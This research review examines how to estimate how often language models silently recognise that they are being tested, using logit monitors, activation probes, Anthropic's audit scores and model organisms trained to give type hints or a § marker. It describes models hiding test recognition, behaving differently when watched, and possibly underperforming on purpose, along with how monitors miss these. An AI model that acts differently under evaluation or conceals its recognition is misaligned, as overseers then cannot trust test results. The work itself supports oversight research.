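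### Reading the probability of an unwritten remark

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes scores called logits and converts them into a probability for every token that could come next. Santiago Aranguri, of the interpretability company Goodfire, uses these probabilities to measure how close a model comes to mentioning a test, whether or not it does.

His logit monitor measures how likely the model is to write a fixed phrase, "The user might be testing", after each sentence of its reasoning. It reads the probability of the phrase's first token, then of the second token given the first, and so on, and multiplies these probabilities. If five tokens had probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02, the phrase would have a probability of 0.00001 at that point. Sampling would need about 100,000 attempts to produce the phrase once, whereas the monitor needs one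 pass through the model. The monitor doesn't alter the original run, so it can't cause the model to recognize the test there, as a question might.

Aranguri compared the monitor with a judge that reads the reasoning and counts remarks. He mainly tested Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prompts from Fortress, a set of questions about national security and public safety risks. The monitor's score for a prompt is the highest probability the phrase reaches at any point in any run of that prompt. He reported the results as AUROC, the ranking score Heidari and colleagues reported for their probe, where 0.5 is guessing.

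| Task | Monitor, before any reasoning | Monitor, one run | Judge counting remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Fortress prompts from real WildChat conversations | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75, even with 100 runs |
| Predict which Fortress prompts produce at least one remark in 100 runs | 0.77 | Better than the judge with 10 runs | Worse with 10 runs than the monitor with one |

A different phrase, "This is clearly a test", reached 0.83 on both tasks before any reasoning. The pattern on the separation task also held for Qwen3-32B and for prompts generated with Petri, a tool in which one model simulates test scenarios for another. The Petri comparison is less convincing because its prompts came with a system prompt and the WildChat prompts didn't. Aranguri acknowledges that this difference may make the two sets easier to separate.

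These scores have limited meaning because neither task checks the monitor against what the model believed in a particular run. In the separation task, the label is the dataset that the prompt came from, but a model may also suspect a test in a real conversation. The phrase is also unfinished, and could continue with "a new recipe" as easily as with "my safety rules". In the prediction task, the label is whether a remark ever appears in 100 runs. If the model recognises a prompt as a test every time but never mentions it, the prompt is labelled negative, and a monitor that correctly gives it a high score is penalised.

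Aranguri found that on Fortress, the monitor's score was almost the same for runs with a remark and runs without. Whether a run contained a remark explained 0.4% of the variation in scores, while whether its prompt produced one in any run explained 24.9%. Leaving out the runs with remarks lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. This is good evidence that the tendency to remark on a test depends largely on the prompt. It does not show that the prompt fixes recognition, because the same result would appear if the model had no belief beforehand and formed one at random just as it wrote the remark. The probability leading up to that moment would still be equal in both kinds of run. Aranguri also notes that the effect on behaviour may come from the remark itself, in which case runs with equal scores could still differ in how much the test distorts them.

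The monitor doesn't produce a recognition rate. An AUROC shows how well the scores rank prompts, and converting those scores into a share of runs with recognition would require a threshold set on runs where it is known whether the model believed it was being tested. The highest probability over many points is not a rate either. The average probability at one fixed point, such as the start of the reasoning, could serve as a lower bound on *v*, and therefore on *a*, provided the phrase really expressed recognition. This bound would be very low, because models phrase their suspicions in many ways. Only 13.3% of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began with the monitored phrase. Adding up the probabilities of every possible remark that expresses recognition would include the other phrasings, but the total would only approach *v*.

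A low score does not set an upper bound on test recognition. As Aranguri acknowledges, the monitor works only if the model assigns more probability to remarks about tests when it recognises one, and training that discourages such remarks would probably lower that probability too. A model that had learned never to mention tests could then score close to zero even if it recognised every one. Activation probes might still detect recognition in such a model, since they don't depend on how likely the model is to mention it.

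## Turning activation readings into a rate

A probe gives each run a score, but estimating an undercount requires a share of runs. To convert the scores into a share, researchers need a threshold and the probe's error rates at that threshold.

### How a probe scores a run

Heidari and colleagues took the 16 pairs of prompts for their probe from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task in the same style, and they differ only in whether they announce a real user or an AI evaluator. The researchers record the activations at each prompt's last token, separately for every layer, and average the 16 differences at each layer:

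*d* = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "AI evaluator")

They then scale *d* to length 1. To score a new prompt, they multiply each number in its activations by the matching number in *d* and add up the results.

An invented model with three activations per layer is enough to show the arithmetic, although real models have thousands. Suppose one pair of prompts produces (2, 1, 0) for the real user and (1, 1, 2) for the evaluator, and another pair produces (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Subtracting the evaluator's activations from the real user's gives (1, 0, −2) and (2, 0, −1). Their average is (1.5, 0, −1.5), or about (0.71, 0, −0.71) after scaling to length 1. A new prompt with activations (1, 5, 3) scores about −1.4, and one with (4, 5, 1) scores about +2.1. Lower scores are more evaluation-like. The 5 in the middle has no effect because the middle number was the same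 for both prompts in each training pair.

Zero has no special meaning on this scale. A model's activations may be shifted in either direction along *d* for reasons unrelated to tests, so an ordinary conversation could easily have a negative score.

The score also depends on where the researchers take the reading. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so all runs of the same prompt get the same score, and recognition that begins partway through a run can't affect the score. Averaging over every token in the prompt has the same limitation. Reading the response as well would include later recognition, but the activations would also reflect whatever the model is writing about.

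### From a score to a recognition rate

Researchers choose a threshold and flag every run on the evaluation side of it. The flagged share, *f*, needs the same correction as a judge's flags, with *a* in place of *v*. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, was 0.88 for the judge in the earlier example, but it is often much smaller for probes for test recognition. If the scores of recognising and non-recognising runs follow bell curves of equal width, then at the best threshold an AUROC of 0.7 gives a denominator of about 0.29, and an AUROC of about 0.65 gives 0.22.

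A probe with a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 60% flags 40% of runs if the model never recognises the test and 62% if it always does. Recognition rates from 0% to 100% therefore span only a 22-point range in the share of runs flagged, so a one-point change in that share corresponds to a change of about 4.5 points in the recognition rate.

Suppose the true recognition rate is 30%. The probe then flags 46.6% of runs, and someone who knows both its error rates exactly can recover the 30%. The table shows how the estimate changes if the sensitivity is right but the specificity is slightly wrong.

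| Specificity used in the correction | Estimated *a* |
|---|---|
| 55% | 9% |
| 58% | 23% |
| 59% | 27% |
| 60% (correct) | 30% |
| 61% | 33% |
| 62% | 36% |
| 65% | 43% |

For small errors, a mistake of one point in specificity moves the estimate by

(1 − *a*) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

points. Here that is 0.70 / 0.22, or about 3.2 points. With a denominator of 0.88, it would be 0.8 points. A one-point mistake in sensitivity matters less at this recognition rate, because the numerator is then *a*, which gives about 1.4 points.

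Estimating the specificity to within one point, at 95% confidence, would take about 9,200 runs in which the model doesn't recognize the test. The small denominator also magnifies sampling error. In an evaluation with 1,000 runs, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 3 points, which the correction increases to 14. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the estimate would be somewhere between 16% and 44%.

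### An early probe and its impossible rates

Work on probes for test recognition largely starts with *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, in which Jord Nguyen and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built a probe from each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, 480 in all. For each training set, they picked the layer with the best AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of questions about whether models understand their own circumstances.

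They chose a probe built from a yes-or-no question about being in a test. In the example they print, both entries ask whether the model is aware of undergoing an evaluation, and only the answer differs, beginning with the option for "yes" in one and "no" in the other. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 in telling testing from deployment. Random directions reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598, so the probe wasn't just detecting long or oddly formatted prompts. But a probe built from "yes" and "no" answers without the context reached 0.682, more than half of the way from guessing (0.5) to 0.816, which suggests that part of the result comes from a general "yes" direction.

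Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises sensitivity + specificity − 1 on the same dataset. This quantity, called Youden's index, is the denominator of the correction. They then applied the threshold unchanged to four sets of prompts for testing deception. It classed as test-like 37% of the prompts in a set called AI Liar, 81% in a role-playing set, 94% in a set about deliberate underperformance and 100% in a set about insider trading. They conclude that current safety evaluations may already look artificial to models.

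Those shares can't be read directly as recognition rates, because correcting them for classification errors puts three of the four above 100%. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.816 implies a sensitivity and specificity of about 74% each. The corrected rates are then 23% for AI Liar and 114%, 143% and 155% for the other sets. Either the bell-curve assumption is badly off or the error rates changed between the dataset used for the threshold and the deception tests.

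There is some direct evidence that the error rates changed. Nguyen and colleagues inspected the highest and lowest scores and found that the probe often scored heavily structured or formatted prompts as test-like, as well as maths questions in the deployment data. In some of the deception sets, where another model had scripted the conversations, versions with deception tended to score as more test-like than honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues call for more investigation before anyone relies on that pattern. If it holds, the probe partly responds to deception, and its false flags would be concentrated in the runs that a deception test is meant to catch.

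*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) extended the method to 15 models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that awareness grows with model size as a power law. According to the study's forum post, the probes were scored by AUROC on the same testing and deployment labels. A higher AUROC means that the activations separate the two kinds of text more cleanly. A large model's activations could separate them perfectly without the model ever believing it is being tested. AUROC doesn't measure how often a model holds that belief, so the power law isn't a trend in *a*.

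### Labels that decide the answer in advance

Researchers could measure error rates on the evaluation itself instead of borrowing them from another dataset. To do that, they would have to label its runs by whether the model recognised the test, which their usual labels don't record.

| Label | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Whether the text came from a benchmark or from a user | Whether the model noticed, and whether the probe responds to topic or format |
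| Stated context | Whether the prompt announced an evaluator | Whether the model would have worked it out unaided |
| Remarks in the run | Whether the model wrote that it was being tested | Whether it recognised the test in the runs without a remark |

Labelling runs by source makes the estimate circular. Every benchmark run counts as a true case, so the probe's sensitivity is the share of benchmark runs it flags, which is also *f*. The correction's numerator and denominator are then equal, and *a* comes out as 100% unless the probe performs exactly at chance.

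Labelling by remarks has the opposite effect. Suppose that 30% of the runs without a remark contain silent recognition. A probe flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so it flags 31% of the runs without a remark. A researcher who treats all of these runs as non-cases will conclude that the probe has a false positive rate of 31% and a specificity of 69%. Applied to the same runs, the correction then gives a silent recognition rate of zero, whatever the true rate is, because this labelling counts every run without a remark as one without recognition. The positive cases are also a practical problem, since a probe trained on them may learn to detect writing about tests.

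Labeling by stated context avoids both problems, because researchers know exactly what the prompt said. But a model that reads the words "AI evaluator" doesn't have to infer that it is being tested, so the probe's sensitivity to an announced test may be quite different from its sensitivity to a suspicion the model formed because a company's emails seemed too convenient. Model organisms such as Donnelly and colleagues' provide the closest thing to a label for recognition itself.

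### Silent models or a different signal?

Heidari and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of probe scores with what models write. Their probe separated tests from real conversations in all six models, while the judge found very few remarks. To see whether the two measures agree on individual prompts from MASK, the honesty benchmark, they compared each prompt's probe score with the judge's grades. They repeated the comparison with random directions in place of the probe.

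| Model | Outputs with a grade above 0 | Probe's peak rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | Below the random baseline |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.188, against a baseline of 0.134 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.159, against a baseline of 0.124 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | Below the random baseline |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | Below the random baseline |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | Below the random baseline |

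The baseline is strict because it is the highest value among ten random directions, not their average, so a weak but real relationship could fall below it.

A rank correlation would also miss a relationship that doesn't steadily rise or fall, for example if remarks were most common at both extremes of the probe score. Heidari and colleagues therefore computed the mutual information, which measures how much the probe score reduces uncertainty about the grade, whatever the shape of the relationship. It stayed below 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). That low value isn't very informative, because the grades vary so little that even a perfect predictor could reach only about 0.24 nats for Olmo3-32B. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because all six models were within about 0.006 nats of that baseline. Reading the activations at the end of the response, after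 the model had written the text that the judge graded, made no real difference.

One explanation is that the models recognise the test without saying so. The probe's design gives this some support, because its pairs hold task and style fixed and the resulting direction still separates benchmarks that weren't used to build it. The weak correlation would also be unsurprising if the models recognised almost every MASK prompt, since the probe would have little variation in recognition to detect and whether a remark appeared would depend on other things. Heidari and colleagues found that steering along the direction makes remarks more common in several models, but this doesn't show that the direction represented a belief in the unsteered runs.

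Alternatively, the probe may be tracking exam-like wording. Heidari and colleagues think their matched pairs make it unlikely that surface features dominate, but they cite Devbunova's warning that prompt format can confound evidence from probes. Matching the pairs removes differences of style from the training data, but the direction could still respond to style in new data.

The results for Nemotron3-49B fit this worry best. When read at the last token, as is usual, its probe does well only in the first few layers (AUROC about 0.8) and is close to guessing after that. Averaged over all tokens, the scores in the middle layers separate MASK from real conversations, but in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of about 0.3. The researchers had set the threshold using grade-school maths problems and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They call the sign of the separation "benchmark-dependent".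 Anyone who used that threshold to estimate a rate on MASK would have a negative denominator without knowing it, and a higher flagged share would then mean less recognition.

The training history of the Olmo models is compatible with both explanations. The AUROC rises after the first stage of assistant training, and the share of outputs graded above 0 rises from 0.5% to 3.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.9% to 3.4% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The direction barely changes in later stages. The models could be forming a belief about tests that sometimes appears in their outputs. But the first stage also teaches a model to treat text as a request from someone and to reason about what that person wants, which could raise both measures without any belief about tests.

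Some of the disagreement must come from the judge. All four printed examples in which a model wonders whether someone is "testing" it come from a part of MASK where the model has to confirm an earlier denial. A follow-up like "Are you sure?" can prompt that thought in any setting. Even a perfect probe for recognition would correlate poorly with grades like these.

The undercount on MASK might be close to 100 points if the probe detects belief, but the same results are compatible with an undercount of zero if it detects exam-like text. A useful next step would be to compare benchmark prompts with real user requests that match them in topic and format, and check how much of the separation remains.

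### The scores in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic can examine the activations of its own models with a wider set of tools. In a white-box audit, the auditor sees a model's internals as well as its output. The published results of these audits resemble recognition rates much more than an AUROC does.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model called out its evaluators or refused to answer in about 13% of cases. Anthropic also looked at features, which are activation patterns that researchers have linked to particular concepts, and found that some grew stronger over training, including one for "fake or suspicious content". These features responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. Contrived emails might activate a feature for suspicious content even when the model takes them to be real, so this was evidence of a trend but couldn't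 show how often the model recognised a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) contains more readable evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card's findings, describes a test in which a user tries to manipulate the model into helping with a darknet marketplace. An "activation verbalizer", a tool that puts activations into words, described the situation as an "adversarial safety evaluation context". The model refused, and the summary attributes the refusal to genuine ethical grounds. If the verbalizer and the summary are both right, the model recognised the test and would have refused anyway.

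By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was turning such readings into scores. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) describes the procedure from that model's system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the readings show no sign of the state being scored. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readings link the state to a specific choice or action. For evaluation awareness, the state is that the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets this shape "a substantive choice".

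| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5 | 32% |

cheema objects that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure leave the prevalence of evaluation awareness "surprisingly unclear". The objection is fair, because the score combines recognition with its influence on behaviour. Let *c* be the fraction of recognising transcripts in which recognition shapes a choice. If the scores are accurate, the published share is *a* × *c*. The 43% could come from a model that recognises every test and acts on this in 43% of cases, or from one that recognises 43% of tests and acts on it every time.

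Under Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, as cheema quotes them, the model may say that it suspects a test but should behave the same either way. A model that followed them perfectly would score 0% on this measure even if it recognised every test. The rise from 36% to 43% could mean that Mythos 5.2 recognises more tests than Opus 5.5, or that it recognises the same number but changes its behaviour more in response. Anthropic would need more realistic tests in the first case and training for consistent behaviour in the second.

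The share of transcripts scored from 2 to 5 would narrow this down, but Anthropic reports only the share at 6 or above. Even the full distribution would leave some uncertainty, because the 2 to 5 range includes both transcripts with clear recognition that has no effect, which belong in *a*, and transcripts with only faint evidence of recognition, which might not. Reporting the two groups separately would give a much better estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

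If the scores are accurate, 43% is still a lower bound on Mythos 5.2's recognition rate in these audits. That figure can include transcripts in which the model also voiced its suspicion, so estimating the undercount, meaning the recognition left unsaid, requires a verbalized rate for the same transcripts. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, but gives no figure. If the verbalized rate were 20%, between 23% and 43% of transcripts would have a score of 6 or higher without a remark, depending on how many of the high-scoring transcripts also contained one. Because voiced suspicion also increased, a higher internal score doesn't necessarily mean a larger undercount.

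According to cheema, Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A score of 6 doesn't indicate either. The model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, or complied with one because it thought nobody could get hurt. It might also have deliberately underperformed on a test of dangerous capabilities, a possibility Anthropic raises in the Risk Report that Kumari describes. All three would count towards the 43%, but they would affect the measured results differently.

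The lower bound depends on the accuracy of the investigator and judge. Suppose that 30% of transcripts truly meet the definition for each of two models, and that the procedure catches 80% of them. With a specificity of 83% for one model and 73% for the other, it would give scores of 6 or higher to about 36% and 43% of transcripts. A difference in false positives could therefore produce the whole gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. These rates are invented, but Fiedler's results for judges that grade exam answers show that error rates can differ between models by more than they do here.

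False positives are a particular risk because the investigator reads the transcript along with the internal evidence. If a scenario is obviously artificial, the investigator may interpret an ambiguous reading as recognition because they expect the model to recognize the test. Anthropic could check for this by pairing some transcripts with readings from an unrelated run. If those transcripts still scored 6 or higher, the scores would be based on the scenario rather than the model's activations.

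Running the same procedure on real use would provide another check. The website Live in the Future gives figures of this kind for a related method, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026. The method trains two copies of a model to turn activations into readable descriptions of their contents and back again. The descriptions reportedly pointed to unspoken awareness of being evaluated on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, 16% of safety tests involving destructive code and less than 1% of conversations with users who had agreed to take part.

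That last figure limits the false positive rate. Even if every flag in the real conversations was wrong, the specificity there was above 99%. If specificity were as high on the coding benchmark, false flags could account for at most about one percentage point of the 26%, and correcting for missed cases would only raise the estimated recognition rate. But user conversations are a weak comparison for coding problems. A benchmark task has a recognisable layout, and a tool that describes activations in words may mention an evaluation whenever that layout appears. Real programming sessions with similar bugs and instructions would be a much better test of the specificity, and so of whether the 26% measures recognition.

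## Checking the estimates on models trained to reveal recognition

None of the estimates so far includes a record of what the model believed in each run. Researchers can create one by training a model to give a harmless sign whenever it thinks it is being tested. If the model gives the sign in a run but doesn't mention a test, it has recognized the test silently. Counting these runs gives the undercount directly.

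The sign doesn't have to be perfect. Like a judge's flags, it has error rates: suppose it appears in a share *h* of recognising runs and a share *b* of all other runs. Subtracting the background rate *b* from the share of all runs with the sign then leaves an excess of

*a* × (*h* − *b*)

The excess is a lower bound on the recognition rate *a*, because *h* − *b* can't be more than 1. This assumes that researchers know the background rate and that only recognition makes the sign more common.

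### Type hints as the sign

Hua and colleagues built the model organism that most of this work uses. Its sign of having recognized a test is the type hint, an optional note in Python code that states what kind of value a variable holds and doesn't change how the program runs. For the simplest version, they trained Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B further on synthetic documents stating that evaluators prefer professional-looking code with type hints, while end users prefer minimal code. This version had no other added training, so any extra type hints should come from its belief about who is asking.

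The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave this model coding problems and told it in the prompt whether it was being evaluated or was in deployment.

| Condition | Type hints in "evaluation" | Type hints in "deployment" | Remarks about the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | About 70% | About 12% | In nearly all of the runs that make up the excess |
| Told to answer at once | About 25% | About 11% | Almost none |
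| Original model, before the documents | 11–12% | 11–12% | Very few |

If we count only recognition that changed the code, the undercount was close to zero with reasoning on and at least 14 points with it off. If we also count belief that left the code unchanged, the undercount could be much larger, because the prompt announced the evaluation and the model may have registered this in every run. In that case *a* is 100%, and the excess measures only how much the belief changed the model's coding style.

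The announcement may also explain why the model mentioned evaluation so readily. After reading "You are being evaluated", it only has to repeat what it was told, but in a realistic test it would have to infer this from subtler cues. UK AISI acknowledges this limitation and adds that training on the documents may make the model more likely to mention evaluation. The results also depended heavily on the prompts' wording, as most other versions of the evaluation and deployment prompts produced much less recognition, voiced or silent.

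In *Can Models be Evaluation Aware Without Explicit Verbalization?*, Kroiz, Kocher and Hua used a version of the organism that had also learned that a fictional company called Wood Labs is always an evaluator. They varied the system and user prompts from obvious evaluation to obvious deployment. Even with reasoning disabled, the model generally wrote more type hints as the prompts looked more like evaluation, so it could act on recognizing a test without first saying that it had.

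Disabling the reasoning didn't always work. About 17% of the responses that should have had no reasoning contained some, and Kroiz and colleagues discarded them. Over 96% of the discarded responses came from prompts with an added hint to consider whether the prompt was an evaluation. If half of all prompts had the hint, they discarded about a third of the responses to those prompts and about 1% of the others. The results without the hint are therefore more trustworthy.

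Kroiz and colleagues also looked at when recognition arises. They took a run that mentioned evaluation, restarted it from seven points in its reasoning and generated 50 continuations from each. When the prompt was openly evaluative, continuations from early points often mentioned evaluation too. When the system prompt mentioned Wood Labs and the question was neutral, they usually didn't, and no earlier sentence seemed to lead up to the remark. These are single examples, but they suggest that a model can form the belief while reading the prompt in one setting and happen to form it partway through its reasoning in another. These two cases imply very different undercounts, as explained in the discussion of repeated sampling.

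### Removing the remarks

UK AISI tested whether removing the simple organism's remarks about the evaluation also removed its recognition. In runs where the organism had mentioned the evaluation, the team went back to the start of the response, or to just before the paragraph with the first mention, and regenerated the text until a monitor found no mention or they had tried 20 times. The new responses still contained type hints about half the time, compared with a background rate of about 10%.

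UK AISI estimates that resampling would leave type hints in about 40% of all evaluation runs, more than the 25% when the model doesn't reason at all. Its explanation is that recognition can affect the output through reasoning that doesn't mention it, for example when the model writes about "professional coding standards" because it thinks an evaluator is watching. A judge would be right not to flag that phrase, even though the model recognised the test in that run.

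Montoya and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two organisms, using matched evaluation and deployment prompts. Resampling the reasoning removed every detectable remark about being tested. The Nemotron organism still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in evaluation than in deployment, and a smaller Qwen3.5 organism used them 65.3 points more often. If recognition alone causes the difference, at least 65% of the Qwen3.5 organism's resampled evaluation runs involved unstated recognition.

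Both studies depend heavily on detecting remarks, because regenerating a run until the monitor finds nothing also selects runs in which it missed something. Suppose the model makes a remark in 90% of attempts and the monitor misses 5% of those remarks. The monitor then passes 14.5% of attempts, and nearly a third of these contain a remark. That could easily produce a 7-point gap. To produce a 65-point gap, the monitor in this example would have to miss at least a fifth of remarks, so missed remarks are less likely to explain the Qwen3.5 result.

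The gaps describe runs in which researchers suppressed remarks about being tested, so they don't estimate the undercount in ordinary runs. The simple Nemotron organism rarely omitted such remarks when it could reason freely. The gaps do show that a developer who regenerates every run containing a remark may be left with many runs in which the model still recognises the test.

### A marker and a trained silence

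Donnelly and colleagues wanted a marker of test recognition that works outside coding, in a model that doesn't talk about tests. They generated about 164,000 documents describing a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models print a section sign (§) in their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents. The trained model printed § but also deliberated at length about whether it should. In a check on eight sets of prompts, § appeared in the reasoning of 56% of runs.

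To suppress this, Donnelly and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro edit the runs to remove any discussion of evaluation or the marker. They first trained the organism to imitate 5,000 edited runs, then used about 32,000 pairs of runs to train it to prefer an edited run to a worse one. In half of the pairs, the worse run was the unedited original. In the other half, the worse run's answer also handled the marker wrongly, by omitting it on a benchmark prompt or including it in a user conversation. After this training, § appeared in the reasoning of only 0.5% of runs.

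For this stage, Donnelly and colleagues kept only benchmark runs with the marker and WildChat runs without it. The training therefore rewarded the organism for using the marker according to the prompt's source, which it could do by learning what benchmarks look like. This makes the marker a weaker sign of belief.

The organism's behaviour varied greatly between sets of prompts. The table gives results with a system prompt that identifies the model as an X100. Two of the columns are for prompts with an added sentence telling the model that it is, or is not, being evaluated. If the model believes that sentence, these columns give *h* and *b* respectively. The last column corrects the ordinary marker rate by subtracting *b* and dividing by *h* − *b*.

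| Prompts | Remarks: test question / intent | Marker | Marker, told "evaluated" | Marker, told "not evaluated" | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17.0% / 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 20.0% / 0.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 11.0% / 1.0% | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% | 76% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 5% |
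| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.0% / 0.5% | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 5% |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 2.0% / 0.0% | 11.7% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 16% |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 2.5% / 1.5% | 4.8% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 5% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated company emails) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | Too few markers |
| WildChat (real users) | 1.5% / 1.0% | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 24% |

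On MMLU, the marker appears in 99.7% of runs and a remark in only 17.0%, so remarks undercount recognition by about 83 percentage points if the marker is accurate. Donnelly and colleagues also compared the two run by run in a sample of 3,457 reasoning passages from all 16 sets. The marker accompanied 714 passages, of which only 93 contained a remark about a test question. Including remarks about intent adds at most four passages, so the verbalization share *s* is about 13%.

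The marker also misses some recognition. In the same sample, 26 passages contained a test-question remark without the marker, which is 22% of all such remarks. If the marker missed silent recognition just as often, the overall recognition rate in the sample would be about 26%, rather than the 21% estimated from the markers alone.

Telling the organism in the system prompt that it isn't being evaluated cuts the marker rate on MMLU from 99.7% to 0.1%. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that the marker depends on the evaluation status and not only on the question format. The questions are the same, so the result does rule out format as the sole cause. But a model that recognised MMLU would have good reason to doubt the statement, so such a large drop may mean that the organism reads it as an instruction about when to print the marker. Telling the organism that it is being evaluated is also a weaker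 test than it seems, because some of the training runs already included a prompt announcing a capability evaluation. Telling it that an enterprise customer is using it leaves the rate on MMLU at 98.3%, which is reasonable because someone can evaluate a model that is already in use.

The marker mostly responds to exam-like cues. It appeared on 72.4% of the prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked on a test question, compared with 16.5% of the others. The pattern reversed for remarks about the user's intent to evaluate, with the marker appearing on 10.6% of the prompts that had drawn such a remark and 23.7% of those that hadn't. On Triggers, the original model voiced suspicion about intent in 27.0% of cases, but the organism printed the marker in only 4.8%. The correction assumes that the organism prints the marker as reliably when it forms a suspicion by itself as it does after an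 announcement, which apparently isn't true on these prompts. The implied recognition rates of about 5% on harmful requests are therefore probably too low.

### Can detectors predict the marker?

The marker provides a label for each run, which earlier tests of probes lacked. Donnelly and colleagues used it to test three kinds of detector on activations from before the marker appeared. They built every detector on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what § meant.

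The linear probes work as described in the previous section. The best of the ten used the average difference between activations just before a remark about testing and those just before an ordinary sentence.

The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. It replaces all the model's layers after a chosen point with a single linear map, which approximates how a small change at that point would alter the final layer. Researchers compute this map by averaging the effect over many prompts and positions in the text. The model's usual output step then converts the result into a probability for every word. Donnelly and colleagues scored each run by comparing the probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "customer" and "production".

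An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation from the organism into the oracle's first layer and ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The score is the difference between the oracle's logits for the two answers.

All three did best at the last position before the organism starts to reason. The table gives the AUROC for separating runs with the marker from runs without it.

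| Prompts | Best probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these medians are somewhat too high, because each comes from whichever of many versions scored best on the same four sets of prompts. Donnelly and colleagues ran 12 neutral directions through the same procedure for choosing a layer, and the 95th percentile of the directions' scores was 0.692, which is higher than the best probe's score. The oracle's training also added little, since the unmodified base model reached 0.580 with its best version of the question. On BBH, the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any of the detectors.

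Scores this low make it very hard to estimate the recognition rate. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged runs shifts the estimated rate by about 3 points at a score of 0.717, the Jacobian Lens's median, but by about 26 points at 0.527, the best score on Triggers. Triggers is also much closer to a safety evaluation than BBH is.

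Donnelly and colleagues tested a direction built from the same 16 pairs of prompts as the probe that Heidari and colleagues used. Its median AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. It scored 0.931 on BBH but only 0.477 on WildChat. The model was not one of the six that Heidari and colleagues studied, but the result weakens the case that their probe finds silent belief in individual runs.

Montoya and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained probes on evaluation and deployment prompts unrelated to coding, and the probes still worked on the coding organisms after resampling had removed the remarks, with AUROCs of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. Those scores probably measure how well the probes separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. If so, the two findings are compatible, because Donnelly and colleagues set a harder task. Their detectors had to find the recognising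 runs within a single set of prompts, where they could not use differences between benchmarks and conversations.

Some of the poor scores may also come from randomness in the label. Donnelly and colleagues ran 200 prompts from each of several sets eight times. On BBH, the marker rate varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the marker were equally likely on every prompt and independent between runs, we would expect about 3.4 points, so its appearance there depends largely on the prompt. On EvalAwareBench, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, close to the 2.3 expected under the same assumptions. Eight repeats allow only a rough comparison. But if the marker there is partly random, no detector that reads the activations before the reasoning begins could predict it well, because those activations are identical in every run of the same prompt.

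### What carries over to ordinary models

The organism's verbalization share of 13% can't serve as an estimate for other models, because Donnelly and colleagues trained it to stay silent. Its share before the suppression stage isn't a natural figure either. The model discussed the marker in most of its runs at that point, because learning the sign had given it a new reason to think about tests. Teaching a model a sign can therefore raise the share that the sign is supposed to measure. The type-hint organisms may verbalize unusually often for the same reason.

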